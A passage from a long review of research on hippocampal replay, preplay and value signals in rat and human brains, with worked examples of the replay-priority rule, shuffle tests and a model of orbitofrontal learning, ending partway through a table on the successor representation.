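need = Σ γⁱ × P(the animal is at that place i steps from now)

Gain measures how much the update would improve the animal's choices at a place. Q_new(a) is the updated value of action a, and π(a) is the probability of choosing it, before or after the update. Need is the expected number of future visits to the place, with later visits counting for less.

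Suppose a rat must pass through three places, A, B and C, to reach food beyond C. At each place it can go on or leave by a side door and get nothing. All its stored values start at 0, so it picks each option half the time. The learning rate is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. On one run the rat happens to go on at every place and finds food worth 10. This raises the value of going on at C to 10, so the rat will always go on from C in future. The values of going on at A and B are still 0, so it still chooses at random there.

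If the rat replays the step from B to C, the value of going on at B becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. The rat will then always go on from B and expect 9. Going on half the time, as it did before, would have earned 4.5, so the gain is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. On its next run it will reach B half the time, one step after A, so the need is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Replaying the step from A to B first would change nothing, because the stored value at B would still be 0.

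| Place | Gain × need just after the meal | Gain × need once the rat has replayed B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 × 1 = 0 | 4.05 × 1 = 4.05 |
| B | 4.5 × 0.45 = 2.03 | 0 × 0.45 = 0 |
| C | 0 × 0.20 = 0 | 0 × 0.41 = 0 |

The rat therefore replays B and then A, in the reverse order of its run. Its expected reward at the start of the next run rises from 2.03 to 4.05 and then to 8.1. Without replay, it would have needed at least two more runs to learn as much.

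The same rule can produce forward replay. Once the rat knows the route and is standing at A, the need is 1 at A, 0.9 at B and 0.81 at C. If replaying each step would bring the same small gain, the rat replays the steps in the order A, B, C. In this theory, planning is replay that updates values the rat needs right away.

The theory also fits an experiment by Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster. Reverse replay became more frequent when they increased the reward at one end of a track and less frequent when they removed it, while forward replay hardly changed. When the reward is larger, the animal can use reverse replay to raise the value it assigns to earlier places on the track. Lowering those values when the reward is missing would help only if the animal had something better to do, and on a plain track it doesn't.

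The weakest part of the theory is the gain, because to calculate it the brain would have to know how an update would change its choices before making the update. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* avoids this problem by selecting what to replay based on how often the animal has had an experience and how places connect. Early in learning, the model often produces the same sequences that Mattar and Daw's rule would pick, and its simulated animals learn nearly as well as those that follow the rule. The brain could therefore approximate the rule without calculating gains.

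The results from the eight-arm maze are a more serious problem. Gillespie and colleagues observe that the rats changed their choices much faster than they changed what they replayed, so replay is unlikely to have supplied the values behind those choices. The task design is also a problem because the researchers picked each new goal from arms that had not yet given a reward in that session, so an old goal was almost never rewarded again on the same day. If a rat had worked out this rule and replayed the most useful steps, it would have had little reason to replay old goals.

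Offline learning could still matter over longer periods. Gillespie and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats replayed an efficient path several trials before they began to use it reliably. That delay is easier to explain if replay gradually improved the knowledge used in later decisions than if replay made the decisions itself.

### Memory without a planning goal

In *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026) explain many of the same results with a model that never calculates a value. They adapted it from models of how people recall lists of words. The model has a layer for the current item, such as a place, and a layer for the current context, a fading mixture of recent items. As the simulated animal moves, the model links each place to its context, with stronger links for places that are new or rewarding.

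At rest, the model activates one place and retrieves the context stored with it. That context activates another place, which changes the context in turn. Suppose the animal has walked through A, B, C and D. The context stored with C contains traces of B and resembles the context in which the animal reached D, so after C the model will probably activate B or D. It cannot activate the same place twice in one sequence, so each step goes to a new place.

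During waking rest, the model receives a cue for the animal's location, which determines the direction of replay. At the end of a track, the cue is for D, whose only neighbour is C, so the sequence runs backwards. At the start, the cue is for A and the sequence runs forwards. During sleep there is no cue, and replay starts from a random place. The model reproduces the effects of reward on replay because rewarding places have stronger links. It also produces paths the animal has never taken, because contexts can join places from separate journeys.

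Zhou and colleagues used one set of parameters for all their simulations rather than adjusting the model to each experiment. They argue that the value-updating theory wrongly predicts that animals always give priority to their present goal and that learning reduces reverse replay more than forward replay. But they assume in their own model that well-practised places become less likely to start a sequence as the animal repeats a task, which stops those places from dominating. They expect some biological mechanism to do this but do not specify one. They aimed to match the general pattern of each result, not its size.

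A model without values can reproduce replay, so neither the direction of a sequence nor its tendency to head toward rewarding places is evidence of planning. The brain may still use replay to learn values or to plan. Animals have trouble learning when experimenters interrupt ripples, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that even this could come from poor storage of the layout.

### Replaying what might be worth trying

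In their rule, Mattar and Daw assumed that the animal knows its environment. Antonov and Dayan extended the rule to animals that do not, by counting what the animal might learn from an action as part of that action's value.

Antonov and Dayan's simplest example is a choice between two slot machines. The animal knows that one pays out 51 per cent of the time. The other has an expected rate of 50 per cent, but its true rate is highly uncertain. Mattar and Daw's rule gives the larger gain to the known machine. Suppose the animal has two pulls left and considers every possible rate for the uncertain machine equally likely. If it plays the known machine twice, it can expect 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 wins. If it tries the uncertain machine first and wins, it should now expect that machine to pay out two times in three, so it stays. If it loses, it switches to the known machine. Starting with the uncertain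 machine therefore gives an expected 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.667) + (0.5 × 0.51) = 1.09 wins. Antonov and Dayan's rule includes this benefit, so it favours replaying the choice of the uncertain machine.

In a maze, an animal following this rule would replay paths to places that it was unsure about and that might be valuable. This could explain why the rats in the eight-arm maze replayed arms they had not visited recently, since an arm may have changed since the last visit. But replaying an arm did not make the rats more likely to visit it, and it should have if replay was meant to prepare them to explore. A better test would be to make an animal less certain about one part of a maze and check whether it replayed that part more and then visited it.

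### The neurons that signal a choice

If replay informs decisions, it has to reach the neurons that make them. In *Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex*, den Bakker and Kloosterman (2025) looked for this connection in six rats. The rats learned four rules by trial and error in a plus-shaped maze: go north, go south, go to the lit arm and go to the dark arm. The researchers recorded from prefrontal neurons in all six rats and from the hippocampus in five.

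About 14 per cent of the prefrontal neurons fired more after a ripple, 5 per cent fired less, and 81 per cent showed no significant response. While a rat was still at the start of the maze, prefrontal activity sometimes represented the arms to either side, with a bias towards the arm the rat would enter. After a rule change, these representations shifted about six to eight trials before the rat's behaviour did. The representations were not linked to the timing of ripples, and the neurons most active during representations of the upcoming choice were those that did not respond to ripples.

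Den Bakker and Kloosterman suggest that neurons that respond to ripples take in information from the hippocampus, and that neurons that don't respond use it later to adjust their map and signal a choice. Gillespie and colleagues similarly propose that replay strengthens knowledge that the brain uses afterwards, perhaps during theta sequences. This later use would explain how replay could be important for good decisions while predicting so few of them.

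However, the two populations are not completely separate. Neurons excited by ripples also fired above their average during representations of the upcoming choice, though by less. A further complication is that, in the three rats with good enough recordings, hippocampal representations of the arm the rat was about to choose were more closely tied to ripples than representations of the other arm. The journal *eLife* called the study useful but judged the evidence incomplete for a clear link between ripple responses and what neurons encode.

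### Replay in people

Studies of human replay mostly use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Researchers show a person pictures, train a decoder to recognise the brain's response to each, and search a later period of thought for the same responses in rapid succession. This method does not identify individual place cells, so human "replay" and rat replay may not be the same process.

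In *Reasoning with programs in replay*, Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues (2025) studied 29 people who carried out short programs in their heads. Each of twelve objects stood for an instruction that applied to a cartoon face. For example, someone who started at the newspaper with a face wearing a crown had to replace the crown with a fedora and go to the spaceship. The spaceship's instruction was to go to the piano if the hat was a fedora and to the key otherwise. Participants had 20 seconds to follow three or four such steps in a combination they had not practised.

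Brain activity represented successive objects on the correct path about 80 milliseconds apart, but only on trials where the person went on to answer correctly. The more accurate participants replayed only the correct path, while the less accurate ones also replayed wrong paths. Activity patterns for the instruction followed each object by up to about 60 milliseconds. These sequences look like part of the reasoning, although people might also have been replaying an answer they had already found.

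The task is particularly relevant to the assembly hypothesis because participants had to predict where a series of steps would lead, without comparing how good the outcomes were. There was one right answer. If the sequences helped participants find it, people use this kind of prediction for something other than planning.

Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found signs of both planning and memory storage in the same people. Before a choice, participants replayed possible future paths more when planning was more beneficial. After they learned the outcome, when they did not need to act soon, they replayed paths they had visited less often recently. Replay may therefore support planning before a choice and memory storage after the outcome. This does not fully settle the disagreement about rats, because the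 rats in the eight-arm maze replayed neglected arms before they chose.

Humans also show evidence of offline learning like Dyna's. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* used brain imaging to link replay during rest to people's later ability to revise their choices. It proposes that surprises, good or bad, mark which memories the brain should replay, because a surprise means that earlier value estimates may be wrong. The brain can measure surprise, unlike gain, without predicting the effect of an update.

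### A memory process that could serve choice

The assembly hypothesis requires prediction circuits that are useful apart from planning, and under the memory account replay is such a case. Rehearsing places keeps an animal's map accurate, even if the animal never uses it to compare routes. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) proposes another use that does not depend on value. The hippocampus would generate sequences as training data for the rest of the brain, so that the brain can improve its model of the world without new sensory input. The same ability would let an animal simulate possible futures when making a decision.

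The value-learning account gives replay less independence, because it holds that replay is selected by gain and need in order to improve choices. This fits the rival view that prediction and valuation evolved together, but it also suggests one way planning could have been assembled in stages. An animal that learned as Dyna does would have a link between its world model and its stored values, but would still choose by model-free control. In the thirsty rat's position, it could turn towards the water only after a rest in which it had revised its values. Evolution could have favoured the link because it produced better habits, long before any animal used it to compare outcomes at a junction.

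Results from an eight-arm maze suggest that replay, at least in living rats, has a use beyond choosing where to go next. Most of the arms the rats replayed while waiting were neither the one they would choose next nor any recent goal, and replaying an arm had no detectable effect on whether they went there.

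## Sequences that exist before experience: the dispute over preplay

The rats in the replay experiments knew the places they replayed, even when the path was new. In George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa's reports of preplay, hippocampal cells fired in sequences that matched tracks the animals had not yet seen. If preplay is real, the hippocampus has sequences ready before the experiences they come to represent. Researchers still disagree about whether preplay is real, and much of the dispute is about statistics.

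### Seen but not visited

Some researchers also use "preplay" for sequences through a place that the animal has seen but not entered. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (2015), Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues let four rats run along the stem of a T-shaped track. A barrier of wooden bars kept the rats out of the two arms but let them see in. The experimenters put food in one arm, let the rats look at it, then moved them to an enclosure to rest. Afterwards they opened the arms and recorded the order in which place cells fired there.

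They then searched the recordings from the rest period for brief bursts of joint firing. Of these bursts, 7.4 per cent matched the order for the arm with the food, compared with 4.9 per cent expected by chance. Matches for the arm without food were no more common than expected by chance. The same was true for every part of the track during an earlier rest, before the rats had seen it.

These rats had seen the arm and had a reason to care about it, so their brains could have built the sequence from what they saw. That ability would help with planning, but it doesn't require any sequence to exist in advance. The dispute is about sequences that precede all experience of a place, because only those could be ready-made parts for planning.

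### A repertoire of fifteen tracks

In *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*, Dragoi and Tonegawa (2010) recorded from mice resting on a familiar track, before removing a barrier to let them into a new arm. Among events with at least four of the new arm's cells active, 14.2 per cent matched the order in which those cells later fired in the arm, forwards or backwards. Chance would rarely have produced more than 3.2 per cent. Most of the matching events did not fit the familiar track, so they were not simply replay.

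The mice might still have treated the new arm as an extension of the old track. To rule this out, Dragoi and Tonegawa recorded from mice that had never been on a linear track. The mice slept or rested in a box whose high walls hid the track from view, and 16.1 per cent of the events recorded there matched the track they later ran on.

*Distinct preplay of multiple novel spatial experiences in the rat* (Dragoi and Tonegawa, 2013) extended the experiment to three tracks. Three rats spent about an hour in a closed box before the experimenters brought the tracks into the room. For each track, 6.6 to 6.8 per cent of the events from that hour matched that track alone. Only 1.5 per cent matched more than one. Over 90 per cent of the cells were active on more than one track, so the tracks differed mainly in the cells' firing order.

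Dragoi and Tonegawa concluded that the hippocampus has a stock of sequences and uses some of them to represent a new place. Nearly 80 per cent of the events matched none of the three tracks. They assumed that these events could represent other tracks and extrapolated that the recorded cells could preplay at least 15 tracks.

The evidence for preplay is the amount by which matches exceeded chance, not the estimated size of the repertoire, which would be large even if cells fired in random order. Dragoi and Tonegawa compared every event with both directions of running and used a 2.5 per cent threshold for each, so chance alone could match up to 5 per cent of events to any one track. At that rate, the same calculation would give random firing a repertoire of about 20 tracks.

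In 2015 Silva, Feng and Foster reported that preplay was no more common than chance would predict. They recorded from hundreds of place cells while rats explored several new tracks. Before the rats had run, the cells fired together in many events, but the order within those events was unrelated to the order on the tracks. This held when the researchers reduced their sample to 15 cells, so the larger number of cells did not explain why their result differed from earlier reports of preplay. Events that traced paths along the tracks appeared only with experience. They did not form if the rats explored under a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many neurons need to strengthen their connections. These results suggest that rats learn the sequences.

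### How a shuffle test works

A few cells will sometimes fire in the right order by luck, so researchers check how often scrambled data match the track order as well as the real data do. Suppose five cells fire in the order A, B, C, D, E as a rat runs along a track, and fired in the order A, B, C, E, D during an event before the run. Five cells can fire in 120 different orders. The exact track order and the four orders that swap one neighbouring pair match at least as well as the event did, and another five match the reverse order as closely. Scrambled data would therefore match this well 10 times in 120, or about 8 per cent of the time, so the event fails the usual 5 per cent threshold. A perfect match in either direction would pass, because scrambled data would produce one only 2 times in 120.

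This test scrambles the cells' identities. Researchers can also shift each cell's place field, the stretch of track where it fires, by a random distance, or divide the event into short time bins and shuffle their order.

These choices can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, if an event has six time bins and cell A fires in the first two, C in the next two and E in the last two, the decoded position moves steadily along the track.

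| Type of shuffle | What it scrambles | Shuffled events that also move steadily in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Time-bin | The order of the six bins | 2 in 90 (2 per cent) |
| Cell-identity | Which place field belongs to which cell | 2 in 6 (33 per cent) |
| Place-field | Where each field lies on the track | 1 in 3 (33 per cent) |

The event easily passes the time-bin test but fails the other two. Real neurons often fire several spikes in a row, so neighbouring bins tend to be similar. Shuffling the bins destroys that smoothness along with any sequence, so a real event can look orderly by comparison merely because it is smooth. The other two shuffles keep each cell's spikes together and test whether the order of the cells fits this particular track, as preplay requires.

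Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, measured how often various methods accept meaningless events as replay. They created these events by scrambling the cell identities in recordings from five rats. With a nominal threshold of 5 per cent, the methods they compared directly accepted between 2 and 18 per cent of them. Among single shuffles, the time-bin shuffle accepted substantially more false sequences than the others. Counting every spike rather than one spike per cell also raised the error rate, to about 17 per cent, because a cell that fires a run of spikes then counts many times.

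Takigawa and colleagues then adjusted every method so that it accepted 5 per cent of scrambled events for each track. The rats ran on two tracks, so about 10 per cent of events should match one or the other by chance. With every method, events from before the run matched at about that rate, while events from pauses on the tracks and from rest afterwards matched more often. The researchers also tested whether an event's spikes, regardless of their order, fitted the matched track better than the other track. Events from before the run did no better on this test than scrambled ones.

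Lenient methods may partly explain the first preplay result, because Dragoi and Tonegawa counted every spike in the mouse study. These methods explain the rat study less fully, because in its main test the researchers counted only each cell's first spike and shuffled the order of the cells, which is one of the stricter controls. They used the time-bin shuffle only in an additional analysis of decoded paths, so the choice of shuffle cannot fully explain the dispute.

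### One set of recordings, three shuffles

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, applied all three shuffles to recordings that Pfeiffer and Foster had made from four rats before, during and after runs on a 1.8-metre track. Older methods tend to give fast sequences a better score even when they are less orderly. Wu and Wei separated speed from orderliness by modelling the decoded position z as a steady movement with random jitter:

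dz = λ dt + σ dW

Here λ is the speed of the sequence, dW is a small random step and σ sets the size of the jitter. In each 10-millisecond bin, the model classifies the activity as moving in this way, staying in one place or jumping at random. The longer an event spends moving, the more sequential it is.

Ripples from waking rest and from sleep after the run were more sequential than all three kinds of shuffled data. The 6,749 ripples from sleep before the run were more sequential than the time-bin shuffles, but only slightly, and not detectably more sequential than the cell-identity or place-field shuffles. Wu and Wei compared the share of real and shuffled ripples that contained over 100 milliseconds of sequential movement, the usual timescale of replay. The share was higher in the real data by 0.64 percentage points in sleep before the run, 4.21 in sleep after it and 16.07 in waking rest.

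By this estimate, fewer than 1 per cent of ripples before the run contained a sequence of ordinary length, even with the test most likely to exaggerate the number. Wu and Wei add that the rats may have known similar places, so even these few sequences could be replay of earlier experience. Foster helped both to make these recordings and to report the earlier negative result, so the two findings are not fully independent, but Takigawa and colleagues found no preplay in separate recordings. Preplay on the scale of the original reports now looks unlikely, though a weaker form could have escaped the stricter tests.

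Grosmark and Buzsáki (2016), in *Diversity in neural firing dynamics supports both rigid and learned hippocampal sequences*, found that two groups of cells contribute to sequences in a new place. One group is mostly fast-firing cells that are not very specific to location and change little between the sleep before a run and the sleep after it. The other is slow-firing cells that become highly specific to places as the animal explores. A sequence on a new track could therefore include some weaker order from before the run, carried by the cells that are least informative about the animal's location.

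### Rats raised in spheres

If the hippocampus has sequences before an experience, they could come from its normal growth or from what the animal did earlier in life. Researchers study young rats to try to distinguish these sources. Farooq and Dragoi (2024), in *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics of rodent hippocampal*, report that rats show preplay of a straight track as early as 17 days after birth, but adult-like theta sequences only at 23 or 24 days. However, young rats could learn from the straight walls, flat floor and corners of an ordinary cage.

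Farooq and Dragoi therefore raised rats from birth in translucent plastic spheres about 58 centimetres across. At 24 days old, five of these rats slept in a rounded box and then ran on a straight track for the first time. The researchers found preplay of the track in these rats, though less than in five rats from ordinary cages. The sphere-reared rats also used more similar groups of cells for the two ends of the track. Four days of experience with straight tracks largely removed these differences.

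A lenient test could create apparent preplay, but it should do so about equally in both groups, so the difference between them suggests that early surroundings affect activity before a run. The sphere-reared rats had broader place fields, which might make matches harder to detect, but Farooq and Dragoi concluded that this could not account for the difference. Their result is weaker evidence that growth alone is enough for preplay, because although the rats had never followed a straight wall, they had spent more than three weeks moving from one place to another.

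### Order from random connections

A network can produce something like preplay without a stored map. Breffle, Germaine and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay of novel environments*, simulated a hippocampal network and randomly assigned its cells to overlapping clusters. Their standard version had 15 clusters, and each cell belonged to 1.25 of them on average. Excitatory cells connected to each other only within clusters, and learning never changed the connections.

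When the simulated animal runs along a track, every cell receives the same signals from landmarks at the two ends, but their strength depends partly on which clusters the cell belongs to. Cells that share a cluster therefore tend to have place fields near each other. During simulated sleep, the landmark signals are off. Random firing then occasionally sets off a burst in one cluster, which can spread to others through the cells they share. Because cells in the same cluster tend to fire in similar parts of the track, a decoder can read the spreading burst as a path.

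Preplay was best in networks with a "small-world" structure, where most connections are local but a short chain of them links any two cells. The clusters of cells must overlap enough for activity to pass easily between them, but not so much that there are no distinct groups to activate in turn.

The network in this model tends to fire in certain sequences, which come to represent a track only when landmarks link them to places. Any brain region with overlapping clusters might do the same, and the researchers note that such clustering is common in the cortex and can arise through ordinary learning. The model shows that preplay needs no special mechanism, but it doesn't show how much preplay occurs in living animals.

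### The first lap of a detour

Another test for ready-made structure is how quickly an animal forms sequences in a new place. Zhou, Sibille and Dragoi (2025), in *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, trained five rats on a square maze and then replaced 50 centimetres of one side with a U-shaped detour 150 centimetres long. The place cells did not simply stretch their old pattern to fit the detour, and cells from the removed segment were no more likely to represent it than cells from elsewhere in the maze. Yet theta sequences representing the detour appeared within the rats' first lap.

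The researchers considered two explanations for why the cells fired in sequence within fractions of a second when the rats had only just begun to walk the route. The first was the timing of individual cells. As a rat crosses a cell's place field, the cell tends to fire earlier in each successive theta cycle, and many cells doing this could produce a sequence. But when the researchers shifted the recorded spikes by small random amounts, this pattern disappeared from single cells while the theta sequences remained. The second was that replay of the detour during pauses could have taught the network the order. The researchers report that such replay was either absent or could not fully explain the sequences on the earliest laps.

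The researchers concluded that the network was drawing on sequences it had already produced during sleep before the detour. The early theta sequences are good evidence that the hippocampus does not have to build a new sequence slowly through replay. The evidence that the sequences existed during the earlier sleep is weaker, because the researchers tested for them against time-bin shuffles. The network may instead have learned very quickly during the first lap, which would fit the finding that the timing of pairs of cells within theta cycles did not match the distance between their place fields until the second lap.

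### Development and evolution

If preplay is real, the hippocampus can produce ordered sequences of activity before they represent anything. A sequence becomes part of a world model, and can contribute to prediction and planning, only after the animal links it to places. The animal would then build its predictions partly from sequences it already had.

But the assembly hypothesis requires prediction circuits to have evolved before planning, and preplay can't show whether they did. A structure that a rat has at 17 days old could have evolved long before planning or along with it. Natural selection might favour ready-made sequences because they let an animal store new memories quickly or, equally, because they let it plan soon after it enters a new place, as the rival view would predict. The absence of preplay wouldn't count against the hypothesis either, since a circuit that has to learn every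 sequence from experience could still be older than planning.

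## Where value signals meet predictions

A hippocampal sequence that represents a path to the food well can't affect a rat's choice unless the brain also registers that the well holds food and that the rat wants it. The assembly hypothesis therefore requires activity that represents a possible future to reach neurons that track value before the animal chooses. Researchers have looked for this link in dopamine neurons, the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex.

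### Value signals without planning

All of these regions do work that requires no planning. Schultz found that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors of the kind that drive model-free learning. The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* reports that in monkeys, these neurons fired less when expected juice failed to arrive, consistent with a negative prediction error.

*The expanding role of dopamine* (Doll and Daw, 2016) describes this kind of learning as an interaction between dopamine neurons and the cells they connect with, especially in the striatum. In the usual account, the striatum stores values and dopamine corrects them. The ventral (lower) striatum is the part most relevant to planning because it receives input from the hippocampus.

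In *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013) varied the reward rats could expect for a correct response and the punishment they risked for an error. Some neurons in the ventral striatum tracked the value of the reward, and others tracked motivation, or how hard the rat was trying.

In monkeys, the ventral striatum also seems to take part in choosing. Strait, Sleezer and Hayden (2015), in *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons*, found cells that encoded the value of an offer, the difference between two offers, and the value of the chosen offer more than that of the rejected one. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* describes activity that at first reflected the value of an object on a screen and gradually came to reflect whether the monkey would choose it. These recordings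 show valuation and selection, but prediction isn't needed to explain them, because the monkeys could see their options and a stored value for each picture would have been enough.

### Reward cells at the choice point

In 2009 Matthijs van der Meer and David Redish looked for signs of valuation in the brains of rats running a maze of successive T-junctions, the same maze in which Johnson and Redish had seen hippocampal activity represent places ahead of the rat. They recorded from the ventral striatum of five rats over 104 sessions. In each session, only one side of the last junction led to food, and the rat had to find out which. Early in a session, the rats lingered at this junction, and their choices improved quickly over the same laps.

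About a third of the cells of the main type responded when food arrived. During the first ten laps, these cells also fired more at the last junction, where there was no food. By laps 61 to 70 the extra firing had disappeared, but the response to food was as strong as before. Decoding also showed that when a rat paused at the junction for more than two and a half seconds, its striatal activity came to resemble the activity at the feeders. The resemblance also increased after a rat took the wrong arm, shortly before it turned back.

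Rats stand still to eat, so these cells might simply fire whenever a rat stops. To check, van der Meer and Redish repeated the analysis with cells that responded at only one of the two feeders on the rewarded side, since a cell that signalled stopping should have responded at both. The one-feeder cells also fired more at the junction. The cells are unlikely to signal a prediction error either, because their response to food should then have faded as the rats learned where it was.

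This is probably the best evidence that rats evaluate an outcome before choosing it. However, van der Meer and Redish did not record from the hippocampus at the same time, so they could not test whether a sweep into the food arm triggered the reward signal. They also measured how strongly the striatum represented food in general, not whether it assigned different values to the left and right arms. Picturing food would help a rat decide where to turn only if the rat connected the food to a particular turn, and *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, a critique of this line of work, notes that little is known about how an expected outcome becomes linked to a particular action.

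In the orbitofrontal cortex, the reward signal seems to come too late to guide the choice. *The Road Not Taken* reports that reward-related activity there rose after a rat at a choice point had reoriented from one option towards another, and fell as the rat ran to the feeders. The activity represented reward in general, not the flavour at either site. The researchers inferred that the rat had already decided when the activity rose. In the striatum, by contrast, the signal was stronger before a rat turned back from an error than afterwards. Turning back from an error differs somewhat from reorienting during vicarious trial and error, so the timing comparison is rough.

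### Joint activity at rest

In *Hippocampus leads ventral striatum in replay of place-reward information*, Lansink, Golstein and colleagues (2009) recorded from the hippocampus and ventral striatum together while rats rested. Joint replay was especially strong in pairs of a hippocampal cell that represented a place and a striatal cell that responded to reward, and the place cell usually fired first. Evaluating imagined places would require this order, but so would storing memories of where the food was, which is how Lansink and colleagues interpret the result.

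*Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (Roscow, Howe and colleagues, 2025) tested what this replay favours. Rats explored a maze with three arms, which initially gave a reward on 75, 50 and 25 per cent of valid visits. The reward was always the same, but a rat that had learned these probabilities would be less surprised to receive it in the best arm (a prediction error of 0.25) than in the worst (0.75).

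The researchers fitted learning models to the choices of six rats. The fit improved when the models included between-session replay that favoured large prediction errors, but not when the replay was random or favoured high expected reward. In three other rats, the researchers recorded neurons during rest after the task. The hippocampal and striatal cells that reactivated together most strongly were those that had fired as the rat approached an arm where it expected a reward. Within the striatum, the most strongly reactivated pairs had fired after unexpected rewards.

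Prediction and valuation circuits therefore exchange signals, but these rats had no choice to make at the time. The results fit Dyna-style learning, in which replay updates stored values, better than they fit deliberation.

### Dopamine and inferred value

Dopamine neurons can also respond to values that an animal infers from its knowledge of the world. Suppose a rat hears a clicker followed by a tone, and gets no food. Later it hears the tone alone, followed by food. When it next hears the clicker, it may expect food, although the clicker and the food were never paired. The model-free rule gives the clicker no value, because the reward r was zero every time the rat heard it and the tone had no value yet.

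In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) found that rat dopamine neurons respond to the inferred value of cues never paired with reward. The same neurons responded in the same way to cues that had been paired with reward. Dopamine prediction errors can therefore reflect learned relations between events as well as past reward.

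While the rat was learning about the tone, the tone could have reminded it of the clicker, and the clicker would then have gained a stored value of its own. The rat's response to the clicker therefore doesn't show that it looked ahead when it heard the sound. Responding to a single cue is also not the same as comparing options.

Dopamine may not be purely a value signal either. According to *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, dopamine neurons in rats also respond when an expected reward is replaced by a different one of equal value, and animals need dopamine to learn some associations that involve no reward. A pure value error would be zero in both cases. If dopamine also helps train the world model, prediction and valuation share a teaching signal and are harder to treat as separate parts.

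### Orbitofrontal values that serve learning

*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence against a simple evaluator. In its version of the two-step task, a rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. Each choice port makes one of two outcome ports light up 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the rat has to enter the lit port. One outcome port gives water on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable times.

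This design separates two kinds of value that most tasks mix. The rat learns how good the outcome ports are but chooses only between the choice ports. A planner computes the values of the choice ports from the outcome values and the known transitions. The rats' choices fitted a model that combined planning with a tendency to repeat past choices and some smaller biases. Adding model-free learning did not improve the fit.

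The researchers recorded 477 units (single neurons or small groups) from the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. When the rat entered an outcome port, 36 per cent of the units encoded how good that port was. At most 7 per cent encoded the difference in value between the choice ports, the quantity a rat would need to choose between them. At most 13 per cent encoded the value of the choice port the rat had picked.

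In nine other rats, Miller and colleagues used light to silence the region on some trials. Silencing it from the rat's arrival at the outcome port until it had finished with the reward made the next choice less like a planner's. Silencing it between then and the next choice had no detectable effect. The timing alone is not conclusive, because a rat might already be deciding on its next choice while it drinks. So the researchers also simulated what would happen if silencing weakened different parts of the planner. They wrote the update of an outcome port's value as

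V ← a × V + b × R + (1 − a − b) × V̄

where R is 1 if the rat got water and 0 if not, and V̄ is the average reward from choosing at random. The old value V summarises the outcomes of earlier trials.

Suppose a is normally 0.6 and b is 0.4, and silencing lowers a to 0.2. Getting water instead of nothing still raises the new value by 0.4. But increasing the old value from 0.3 to 0.7 now raises the new value by only 0.08 (0.2 × 0.4) instead of 0.24. The rat still learns from the latest outcome but loses much of what it learned from earlier ones. Weakening other parts of the planner has different effects.

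| What is weakened | Influence of the latest outcome on choice | Influence of earlier outcomes on choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: values of the choice ports | Falls | Falls |
| Simulation: effect of reward on learning | Falls | Unchanged |
| Simulation: old values of the outcome ports | Unchanged | Falls |
| Rats: orbitofrontal cortex, during the outcome | No detectable change | Falls |

The rats' behavior matched the simulation with weakened outcome values. Miller and colleagues concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex signals the expected reward to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, which updates the mechanism that makes the choice.

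One weakness is that each rat experienced the same transition probabilities throughout its training. Akam and colleagues showed that a learner in this situation can infer which outcome port is currently good and follow a fixed rule for which choice port to use. A rat doing this would not compute values for the choice ports, so we would not expect its orbitofrontal cortex to represent them. The finding that the region's signals serve learning would still hold, but we would learn less from it about how a planner chooses.

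Other experiments do link the orbitofrontal cortex to choice. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed activity in both the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum to decide which opportunities to pursue. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) found that when monkeys saw two options one after the other, many neurons encoded the difference in value once the second option appeared. *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices* (Witkowski, Henein and colleagues, 2026) reports that in people, cues for particular rewards evoke expectations of those rewards in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex.

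To reconcile these results, Miller and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex may help to revise an animal's strategy, whenever that revision happens. In their task, it would happen between one outcome and the next choice, so it looks like learning. In a task with newly presented options, it might happen just before the choice and look like deliberation. Experiments with flavoured rewards fit this idea. Rats that have just eaten their fill of one flavour normally change their choices, and silencing the region impairs this change. In the same kind of task, silencing it did not affect choices in general.

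If this is right, the usual view that an evaluator scores each imagined outcome at the moment of choice is at least incomplete. A rat could do much of the evaluation beforehand and arrive at the choice port with its preference already updated. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex still made the rats plan less well, because planning depends on accurate outcome values. The orbitofrontal cortex would maintain those values, while another region would compare the options.

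### Prediction and value in one sum

Joining predictions to values need not involve imagining anything step by step. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, propose that the hippocampus holds a successor representation, the table of expected future visits. If M(s, s′) is the table's entry for visits to s′ from s, with later visits counting for less, the value of s is a weighted sum:

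V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward at s′. Suppose a left corridor ends at a food room and a side room, and a rat has been in the habit of entering the food room nine times in ten. A right corridor leads only to a water room. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the entries that matter are:

| Starting from | Food room | Side room | Water room |
|---|---|---|---|
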